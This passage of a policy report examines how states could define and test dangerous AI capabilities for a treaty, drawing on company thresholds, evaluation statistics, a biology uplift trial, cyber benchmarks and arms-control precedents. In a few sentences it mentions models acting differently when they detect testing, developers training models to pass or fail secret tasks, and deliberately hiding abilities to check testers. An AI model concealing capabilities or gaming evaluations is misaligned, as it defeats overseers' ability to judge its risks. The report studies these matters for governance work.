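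| Elicitation | The time, tools and skill that go into getting good work out of the model | How hard an attacker would try |
| Cut-off | An overall view of the evidence, not a single score | How much help is too much |
| Decision | Anthropic's | Whether to trust a company's verdict on its own product |

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, found no consensus on how best to build a threat scenario, meaning a model of how an AI capability leads to harm. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods but doesn't specify them. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate how likely each one is. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI model, because people can use it for almost anything.

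In May 2026 Anthropic changed the scenario behind its CB-2 threshold to more closely match the threat it was worried about, according to its log of policy changes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August assessment, that the new version considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. He thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries that it leaves out other routes to a novel weapon.

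The definition of a capability can be ambiguous even when it includes a number. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research used to mention compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean AI doubling either the speed at which AI systems improve or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the speed of improvement. The distinction matters because METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has estimated that AI speeds up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. That range runs from below 2 to above it, so it would be unclear whether the threshold had been crossed even if everyone agreed on which quantity the estimate measures.

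Elicitation is the effort and tools testers use to bring out the most a model can do. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try a problem several times and keeping the best answer, or asking it to reason step by step. The company thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models, but a more thorough outside tester would probably have reported higher scores for the same model.

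Anthropic makes the final decision itself, although outsiders have some say. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request an external review of its risk reports. According to Mowshowitz, it did not request one for the August report. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in an earlier report. It published one review of the text it first received and another that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Most companies show less evidence of oversight. Stelling and colleagues gave the median company a score of zero for having a senior executive dedicated to risk.

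### How two honest testers can disagree

Suppose a treaty restricts any model that completes at least half the tasks in a hacking test, and one model would complete 45 percent of all the tasks that testers might reasonably set. That model should fall just short of the line. But if testers give it only 20 tasks, the result depends partly on which 20 they happen to choose.

The chance that it completes exactly *k* of the 20 tasks is C(20, *k*) × 0.45ᵏ × 0.55²⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* tasks from 20. The chances for every result from 10 to 20 add up to about 41 percent. The table shows how this total changes with longer tests, and how often two states would reach opposite verdicts if each ran its own test of that length.

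| Number of tasks | Typical error in the score | Chance that the 45 percent model reaches the line | Chance that two states disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 points | 41% | 48% |
| 40 | 8 points | 32% | 43% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 9% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.1% | 0.2% |

With 20 tasks each, the two states would disagree almost half the time even if neither cheated. Each might still suspect the other, especially if the state that found the model safe was home to the company that made it. A government could also exploit chance without falsifying anything. If it ran three different 20-task tests and published only the highest score, that score would reach the line 79 percent of the time.

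Longer tests help only if the tasks are really different. Two hundred variations on ten problems may reveal little more than the ten problems would. Realistic tasks take experts a long time to write, and tests with people in a laboratory cost much more than tests on a computer.

Drafters could instead specify how sure a tester has to be. Suppose the restrictions apply unless the test shows with 95 percent confidence that the model's true rate is below half. A model would then be exempt only if it completed no more than 5 tasks out of 20, or no more than 87 out of 200. A model with a true rate of 45 percent would be exempt only about 6 percent of the time on the short test and 36 percent on the long one. If the restrictions applied only when a test showed with the same confidence that the rate was *above* half, that model would almost always be exempt. Statistics can't determine which rule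 is right, so states would have to negotiate who gets the benefit of the doubt, as the EU did when it made its compute threshold a presumption that developers can challenge.

### Test conditions and fast-moving scores

A longer test doesn't help if testers use different setups. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the result, as Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and the same model scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup.

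If a treaty had drawn its line at 75 percent on ARC-AGI-3, one state could have truthfully reported that Astra was over it and another that it was under, because its score depended on the test setup. A treaty that specified the standard setup would have restricted Anthropic's Fable 5.2 but not Astra. Fable scored 79 percent on that setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure anything dangerous, but a test of hacking could have the same problem.

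A standard test setup treats every company alike. A setup adapted to each model gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could do, since the attacker would look for the tools that suited the model best. A treaty concerned with danger should probably use the adapted setup, but then testers have no obvious point at which to stop improving it.

Testers even differ in how they count a success. Epoch AI's review of Claude Mythos Preview lists the scoring methods for about fifteen cybersecurity tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reports how often a model succeeds on a single attempt at its capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI has counted a task in its own capture-the-flag exercises as solved if at least one of 12 attempts works. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt would score 10 percent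 under the British rule and, if the attempts were independent, 72 percent under OpenAI's. In practice, a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again for the same reason, so the gap would be smaller.

The scores also change quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that people could solve all of the new benchmark's puzzles, while frontier models scored under 1 percent. Eight months later Astra had a perfect score. AI's cyber capabilities have also grown faster than forecast. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that in November 2025 the UK institute estimated these capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then substantially exceeded that trend.

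Once most models score near the maximum, a test no longer shows which are more dangerous. The parties to a treaty would then need a new test and a new cut-off, perhaps every year. States took much longer than that to update the chemical weapons lists after the Salisbury attack.

Some models also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, and Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* acknowledges that this may be more common than the company believes.

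### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that answer biology questions well also help novices in a laboratory. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and a stockroom that included materials they didn't need.

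The study randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The difference in this main result was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Its designers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

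Other results point towards a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the internet group, though the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

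A government that wanted to restrict these models could cite the 1.4 figure and the upper end of the range, while one that opposed restrictions could cite the result for the main outcome, which the researchers had chosen before the trial began. Hong and colleagues note that experts have no agreed standard for how much help to a novice is meaningful. Because CB-1 contains the word "meaningfully", even a much larger trial could not have settled whether the models had reached CB-1.

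The participants may also not have made the best use of the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Real attackers might be more skilled, or have software that guided them through the work. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst case. But the participants' task was also easier than an attacker's, because they didn't have to obtain materials or equip a laboratory.

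The results were also out of date when the researchers published them in February 2026. Anthropic, which supported a long laboratory trial of this kind, complains that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A treaty body that relied on the most realistic tests would always be judging old models.

### Mythos and software flaws

The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026, was easier to resolve. Anthropic said the model was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly on many tests and had caused no catastrophe.

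Epoch AI combined the roughly fifteen tests into a single index. Most of the tests measure how well a model exploits flaws. On the index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Much of the disagreement came from mistakes about what people were comparing. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the companies in Anthropic's access programme had a newer, stronger one. Several of the tests were also nearly saturated, so both models scored close to the maximum. The results changed after testers tried the newer version on harder tests. The UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, for example, reports that the model was significantly better at multi-step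 simulated attacks. It completed one of these simulations in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Epoch AI, and no other model had completed that simulation.

Epoch AI could not settle whether Mythos Preview was much better at *finding* flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that other AI scanners had already examined.

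A treaty threshold on "finding and exploiting" flaws would therefore have given a clear answer about one ability and an unclear answer about the other. The index also relies on judgement. In one test, some of the flaws can't be exploited in the required way, so Epoch AI treated 65 percent as a perfect score. It checked that other reasonable ceilings wouldn't have changed the result, but most governments would check less before announcing that a rival had broken a treaty.

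### The decision on Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. The decision also covers Fable 5.2, the version of the same model with stronger safeguards.

Part of the evidence came from an exercise, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), in which teams used the model for two research problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. Each problem had 16 participants, and 13 of those working on bacteriophages and 14 of those working on rare earths said they could not have done the work in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5.

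But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best one came from a team of bacteriophage experts. The model's answers were often wrong about which technical details mattered and overstated how new its ideas were. Some of the teams' difficulties came from the software around the model, so a better interface might have improved the results.

Whether this amounts to replacing an expert depends on which parts of an expert's work are needed. The model evidently did much of the reading and calculation, but it lacked an expert's judgement. Anthropic's conclusion seems reasonable, and Mowshowitz agrees with it. But he describes the company's threshold decisions as "a function of vibes" and wants to know what higher score would have counted as crossing CB-2. Each new model does a little better than the last, and someone may eventually work out how to get around the models' weaknesses.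 Mowshowitz isn't convinced that this kind of exercise would warn of that.

The same difficulty has come up with automated AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached its threshold for this capability, and that doing so required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It decided to also publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models rather than rely on those assessments alone. Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the current version of the threshold.

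A company can act on an overall impression and err on the side of caution if it's unsure. A treaty body would find this harder, because a government that objected to its verdict would want to see the rule and check the reasoning. If the rule were only that experts found the evidence worrying, the government could find other experts who disagreed.

### Whether thresholds are neutral

A capability threshold describes a system, not the people who use it. A model that is good at breaking into networks gets the same score whether it belongs to an army, a hospital or a rebel group, so negotiators can avoid arguing over whose cause is just, the question that has held up the draft terrorism convention. Disagreements over test scores are also at least partly about facts. For example, the argument over Mythos Preview narrowed within two months, once people compared the right version on harder tests.

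Choosing which capabilities to test is more political, because negotiators can guess whom each threshold would affect. A limit on exploiting software flaws, for instance, would have applied to American companies first. A government whose companies were behind could support a strict limit and would lose little at first, while the leading country would have reason to prefer a loose limit, or one that its companies already had safeguards for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now presents its thresholds as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's competitors, and the governments that support them, could object to thresholds chosen by a rival, even if they were well chosen.

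The threat scenario can also bring back the question of whose violence counts. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons. That makes sense for a company deciding what to guard against. If the same words appeared in a treaty, a middle-income country might ask whether the drafters had it in mind, and why richer states' programmes didn't matter. This is an extrapolation from a company's policy, but the objection closely resembles the OIC's complaint that the draft terrorism convention would cover armed groups and leave out soldiers.

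States could also try to change a threshold once they knew which models were about to reach it. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and other leading companies to rewrite or otherwise get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below it. Anthropic says it has revised its policy four times since February 2026, and that the current version has been in effect since July. Some of these changes were probably improvements.

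The novice trial shows how testers can change a cut-off without raising suspicion. After it ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because of limits in the materials they had supplied. They did not yet know which results came from which group, so they couldn't have been favouring either. Governments negotiating a cut-off for AI would usually know whose model was close to it. They could partly follow the researchers' example by fixing the cut-off before testing and letting a technical body revise it only between rounds.

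Capability thresholds would therefore probably avoid the argument that has blocked the terrorism convention, but they would lead to disputes about commercial and military advantage. Those disputes may be easier to settle, because governments can trade advantages. A state might accept a strict cyber threshold in return for access to the models that passed, but few governments would trade away the claim that a particular struggle is legitimate. Exempting military systems would undo much of this benefit, because the rules would again depend on who held the model.

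### Joint testing and neutral testers

If two states tested a model together, they would at least share a single result, obtained with the same version, setup and number of attempts. Neither could run several tests and publish the most convenient result. The United States and the Soviet Union took measurements at each other's nuclear test sites in 1988 for a similar purpose.

Joint testing would do less to reduce errors caused by chance. If each state contributed 20 tasks to a shared test of 40, the model with a true success rate of 45 percent would still reach the line 32 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent on a test of 20. The two states would agree on the result, but it could be wrong. They would need several hundred tasks to make such an error unlikely.

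A neutral organisation could go further by building up a large stock of secret tasks. Secrecy matters because a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to pass or fail them. But states would then have to trust tasks they couldn't see. One solution would be to let each state's experts inspect a random sample, which the organisation would then retire.

The OPCW can send parts of the same chemical sample to at least two laboratories from different countries, and laboratories must keep passing proficiency tests to stay on the OPCW's list. A similar system might work for AI. An organisation could train a model to hide an ability unless prompted in a particular way, then see which testing institutes discover it. Unlike testers of real frontier models, the organisation would know the right answer in advance. States would have more reason to trust institutes that regularly found such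 hidden abilities.

A test's neutrality would also depend on who funded and staffed it. The novice trial was unusually careful, but one of its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which had a representative on the advisory board. The funders had no authority over the design, and the results show no sign of bias, but a government that disliked the findings could still object to the funding. Many of the people who can get the most out of a frontier model also work for the companies that build them, or recently did.

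Access would probably be the hardest problem. To see what a model can do, testers need a version without safeguards, and a thorough test of its hacking ability could leave them with a list of working attacks. Neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other's testers that kind of access to its best model. Testers could work on the developer's premises and take away only the scores, but they would then depend on the developer to show them the real model and give them enough computing power.

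Even a trusted tester could report only that a model completed, say, 62 percent of the tasks under stated conditions. States would still have to agree in advance on what they must do when a model gets such a score.

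## Voting rules, number of parties and beliefs about risk

How easily states could agree on what must follow from a test score depends partly on how their forum makes decisions. Diplomats working on the draft terrorism convention seek consensus, so a text passes only if no state formally objects, though some may dislike it. The UN General Assembly could vote on the convention, as it does on many resolutions, but its members have so far chosen not to.

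### How consensus produces deadlock

Consensus gets harder quickly as a group grows. If each government independently has a 95 percent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all *n* governments accept it is 0.95ⁿ.

| Group | Members | Chance that nobody objects |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 2 | 90% |
| G20 | 21 | 34% |
| Parties to the UN convention that covers autonomous weapons | 128 | 0.14% |
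| All UN members | 193 | 0.005% |

The real odds are better, because negotiators can revise a text and a lone objector comes under pressure to give way. In the terrorism talks, though, each objector has allies. The OIC has 57 members, and the United States and Britain are among the governments that want a broad exclusion for soldiers. Either side can block the text indefinitely.

Negotiators also treat the draft convention as a package, with no article final until all are agreed, so the articles they settled by 2002 still have no legal effect. A government that does not need the convention only has to wait. Most countries passed terrorism laws after resolution 1373, which probably makes waiting easier.

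A vote would produce a text, but the states that matter most might not join. In 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the disarmament conference in Geneva, which works by consensus. Australia took the treaty to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But it can enter into force only once 44 named states, including India, have ratified it, and India has never signed. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty. The General Assembly adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3, and it took effect the following year. But Russia abstained and has not joined, and the United States signed the treaty without ever ratifying it.

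It is unclear who would win a vote on the terrorism convention. If all 193 UN members voted and adoption needed a two-thirds majority, 129 votes would be enough, and the OIC could not block the convention alone. But the Non-Aligned Movement has about 120 members, and although India and some others would probably not vote with the OIC, a text close to the OIC's might still attract more votes than the Coordinator's. Western governments therefore have their own reason to prefer consensus. The losing side could also refuse to ratify, and an extradition treaty is of little use if the countries where suspects hide stay out. When the United States forced a vote on the UN's counter-terrorism strategy in July 2026, less depended on the outcome because the strategy is not binding.

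### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The closest AI precedent is the effort to regulate autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. States discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. They took up autonomous weapons in 2013. They held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, then set up a group of governmental experts that has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

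For years the main military powers used very different definitions of autonomous weapons. The American definition, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, covers weapons that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". In 2018 China proposed a far narrower definition, under which a weapon had to be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately and learn from its surroundings in ways people didn't expect.

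A drone that circles over a battlefield and dives at any enemy radar it detects meets the American definition but probably not the Chinese one, since it doesn't learn and its attacks aren't indiscriminate. China said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but under its own definition the ban would have restricted almost nothing that armies wanted.

On 4 September 2026 the expert group agreed on a definition by consensus. It covers a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", without its operator intervening. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that a system's capabilities are what count. According to a United Nations transcript, the group had considered and rejected proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. Nigeria praised the wording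 as clear and technologically neutral, according to another transcript.

This is encouraging for an AI treaty based on capability, because the United States, Russia and China all went along with it. But the capability in question is unusually easy to describe, since a weapon either needs its operator to choose the target or doesn't. Help with designing a pathogen is harder to describe because it comes in degrees.

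Even this definition has unclear edges. The chair's explanation implies that it would not cover the drone if soldiers had identified a particular enemy formation and sent the drone to attack it. It would cover the drone if they told it to look for radars and choose among them. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, describes another problem. Earlier drafts required the components of a weapon system to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The final text says only that the components are "operating together". The chair said that the new wording meant the same and avoided terms that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same, because the new wording, read literally, could cover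 any sensor in a network that might contribute to an attack.

The need for consensus also led the group to leave things out. In den Bosch removed one paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while the weaker "should" risked diluting states' existing obligations. In the transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Austria regretted the deletion and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Belgium had earlier warned against a "consensus spree" of deletions, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

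Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that it created no new obligations, and said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty. Other governments may have found the definition easier to accept for the same reason, much as they accepted the 1994 declaration on terrorism, which could not be used to extradite anyone.

The parties then had to decide what to do with the definition at the review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that humanitarian law already covers these weapons, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and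 put off deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Russia had openly given its reasons in September. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and considerable advantages in the weapons. It also said that taking the subject to another forum would be counterproductive, as one would expect from a state that has a veto in this one. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes campaigners who name India and Israel as opponents of treaty negotiations too.

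A vote would have gone differently. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all of them are parties to the convention, they make up 77 percent of its members, which is more than two-thirds. These states could negotiate elsewhere, as others did over cluster munitions, but probably without the United States and Russia.

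States in the terrorism talks mostly agreed on the offence but stalled over who should be exempt from it. In the Geneva weapons talks, the states that built or wanted the weapons did not need an exemption, because they could block binding rules. If the AI talks use the same voting rule as Geneva, agreeing on a definition may be easier than agreeing on binding limits.

### How states defined aggression

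States have agreed on other contested definitions, usually by limiting their consequences. The General Assembly adopted a definition of aggression by consensus in 1974, after a committee of 35 states worked on it for about six years. It defines aggression as a state's use of armed force against another state's sovereignty, territory or political independence, and lists examples such as invasion, bombardment, blockade and sending armed bands across a border.

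The drafters managed this by leaving the final decision to the Security Council. Striking first is only initial evidence of aggression, and the Council can conclude otherwise if the circumstances justify it. It can also treat unlisted acts as aggression. The definition was guidance for the Council, so the five permanent members could still veto any finding against themselves or their allies.

The definition also dealt with liberation movements. Under Article 7, nothing in it affects the right of peoples under colonial or racist rule "to struggle to that end" (self-determination) or to seek support. The article doesn't specify whether the struggle may be armed, so governments could read it either way. The same phrase appeared in the preamble that the terrorism negotiators discussed in 2005, but it didn't resolve their disagreement. One likely reason is that a criminal court applying the draft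 convention would have to decide what "struggle" allows, while the Security Council can avoid the subject.

In 2010, the states that had joined the International Criminal Court met in Kampala and gave the definition legal consequences. They copied the 1974 list into the court's statute and made aggression a crime. Only people who can control or direct a state's political or military action can commit it, which excludes ordinary soldiers, and the attack must be a "manifest" violation of the UN Charter.

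They also restricted whom the court can try. The court has been able to hear aggression cases since July 2018, but unless the Security Council refers a case, it has no jurisdiction over aggression committed by nationals of non-member states or on those states' territory. Members can also opt out. Russia is not a member and can veto a referral, so the court can't try its leaders for aggression against Ukraine, although it can try them for war crimes committed there. In 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed to set up a separate tribunal for aggression.

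The agreement therefore gave up jurisdiction over the leaders of several major military powers, including the United States, Russia and China. States negotiating an AI treaty might similarly agree on what counts as a dangerous capability if the duties applied only to governments that opted in, but the two governments with the most frontier developers could then endorse the definition without accepting the duties.

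### How states defined cluster munitions

Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. Many of these explosives fail to go off at first, and they kill civilians years later. In 2006 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions. Norway then invited willing states to negotiate one outside the convention, and 107 of them adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008.

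The Convention on Cluster Munitions covers munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. Some governments wanted to keep newer weapons that they considered more accurate. The negotiators exempted a weapon if it meets all five of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and attack a single target;
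- each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism;
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it if that mechanism fails.

The German SMArt 155 artillery shell carries two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles, and it remains legal under the Convention on Cluster Munitions. An inspector can check most of the treaty's conditions for exempting a shell by taking it apart. The conditions are the same for every army, so nobody had to decide whose cause was just, which terrorism negotiators would have to do under some versions of the exclusion clause.

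The trade-off was lower participation, with the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel staying out of the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The convention also lets parties fight alongside allies that still use the weapons. Russia and Ukraine, neither of which has joined, have both used them since 2022, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the convention in 2025, citing the threat from Russia.

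The treaty still had a considerable effect. By the end of 2023 its parties had destroyed all their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions. The last American manufacturer announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, although the United States had not joined the treaty.

An AI treaty would lose more from the absence of the United States and China than the Convention on Cluster Munitions has. A country that gives up cluster munitions removes a danger that it controls, but most countries have no frontier model to give up. They could still ban domestic sales of any model that exceeded the treaty's limits. That might influence a company with many European customers, but not a military programme.

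### Whether fewer parties would help

Since most frontier developers are American or Chinese, an agreement between their two governments could cover much of what a global treaty would. If each government had a 60 percent chance of accepting a text, both would accept it 36 percent of the time, slightly more often than all 21 G20 members would if each had a 95 percent chance. But the two governments don't decide independently, and each may distrust a text because the other likes it.

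The nuclear test ban of 1963 is a good precedent. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished it in less than two weeks, after years of talks that had included more governments. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and more than 100 states later joined. France and China did not, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Their tests did not undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint, but one uncontrolled AI system or one set of stolen model weights might do much more damage.

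American and Chinese contacts on AI are at a much earlier stage than the 1963 talks. Press reports called the September 2026 dialogue the first, although officials from both countries had discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 without issuing a joint statement. In September, the two governments agreed to discuss a mechanism for reporting incidents. Such a mechanism would be a sensible start because it can work with a rough definition of an incident, since little harm is done if one side reports too much. A ban would need a more precise definition because a government would give something up each time the definition applied.

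Others could block even an agreement between two countries. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, and the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can usually abandon it. Limits on chips would also need cooperation from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make advanced chips or the machines and materials used to make them. The draft superintelligence agreement would initially put the United States and China in charge but asks every other country to accept its limits, so the two would eventually have to persuade states that had no part in writing them.

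### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to use the G20, which it will chair in 2027, to find a middle way. The group includes the United States, China, Russia, India, the European Union and the African Union. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker. The Prime Minister's Office has published four "guardrails" for the proposed Manchester Compact. The table lists the terms they leave open and some disputes that might follow.

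| Guardrail | Undefined terms | Possible dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what "we" want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in | "We"; "step in" | Whose wishes count, and whether someone must approve each action or only be able to stop the system |
| Developers disclose the risks they know of and report incidents quickly | "Risks"; "incidents" | How serious an event must be |
| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | "Independent" | Whether a rival government's testers qualify |
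| AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors" | "Good"; "bad actors" | Whether rebels, dissidents or states under sanctions are "bad actors" |

The term "bad actors" raises the problem closest to the old dispute over who counts as a terrorist. Nearly everyone would agree that a gang planning a poison attack are bad actors, but Saudi Arabia and Britain, both G20 members, already disagree about which critics of a government are terrorists. Leaving the term undefined does little harm in a press release, but a rule requiring companies to deny bad actors access to AI would need a list of them or a test for identifying them.

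Burnham's central principle, that humans must always keep control of AI, could also mean several things, as the autonomous weapons talks have already shown. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of human control, and Turkey said references to control should not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Britain's announcement doesn't mention armed forces or intelligence agencies, so it is unclear whether the compact would cover them.

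The first guardrail also has a technical problem. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter in which the UK's AI Security Institute told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The guardrail would therefore rule out either every frontier model or none, depending on how strictly it is read. The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these might provide a workable test.

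In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, an assessment for the London think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can use its presidency to lead on safeguards against losing control of AI, but needs the support of the United States and China. That support will be hard to get. The Greek news site Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), summarising a Politico report, mentions American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. In September the G20 approved American-backed guidelines for "flexible" AI governance, which China also accepted, according to the newsletter Moveable Feed's *The G20 Bets On Light‑Touch AI Rules* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at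 home, which makes its position a little awkward.

The G20 decides by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. The most likely result is probably a statement that keeps the four guardrails vague enough for everyone to accept. It could still be useful if it gave the institute's standards some official backing and governments then applied them at home. Britain is also working on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). That group could agree on more precise terms, but its agreement would have the same gap as the cluster munitions treaty.

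### Disagreements about facts and about interests

So far this report has mostly assumed that governments disagree because they want different things. Sarosh Nagar's *Governments Can't Agree on What AI Actually Is* (Foreign Policy, May 2026) accepts that interests and values matter but argues that most writing on the subject underrates disagreements about the technology itself.

Nagar describes two disagreements about AI. One is over the word "AI", which some people use for chatbots, others for a future superintelligence and others for ordinary machine-learning software. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have compared this to discussing transport with only the word "vehicle". The other, which Nagar considers more important, is over how fast and how much AI will change the world. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a "nontrivial but modest" economic effect over decades,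 while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects rapid change in nearly every part of society.

The confusion over the word is probably the smaller obstacle to a treaty, because drafters can say which systems they mean. The expert group in Geneva did this for autonomous weapons while its members still disagreed about almost everything else. The disagreement over speed is more serious, because a government that expects slow change will see a treaty on catastrophic AI as a real sacrifice to prevent an imaginary danger.

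Evidence can narrow a disagreement of this kind. When states adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, many in industry still doubted that the gases it restricted had done much harm to the ozone layer. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone had already declined over much of the northern hemisphere, and within weeks DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making the gases. DuPont was also developing substitutes, so it could afford to act on the evidence. When parties can't afford to act, they can accept the evidence and still disagree about what to do. On climate change, governments approve the summaries of the UN panel's reports line by line but still argue about who should cut emissions and who should pay.

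Both camps in the dispute over the draft terrorism convention know what happens when an armed group attacks an army post in occupied territory. They disagree about what to call it, so no laboratory result could settle the dispute. Russia and Austria don't seem to disagree much about what autonomous weapons can do, either. The prospects for agreement on AI may be better because much of the argument is still about what the systems can do and how soon.

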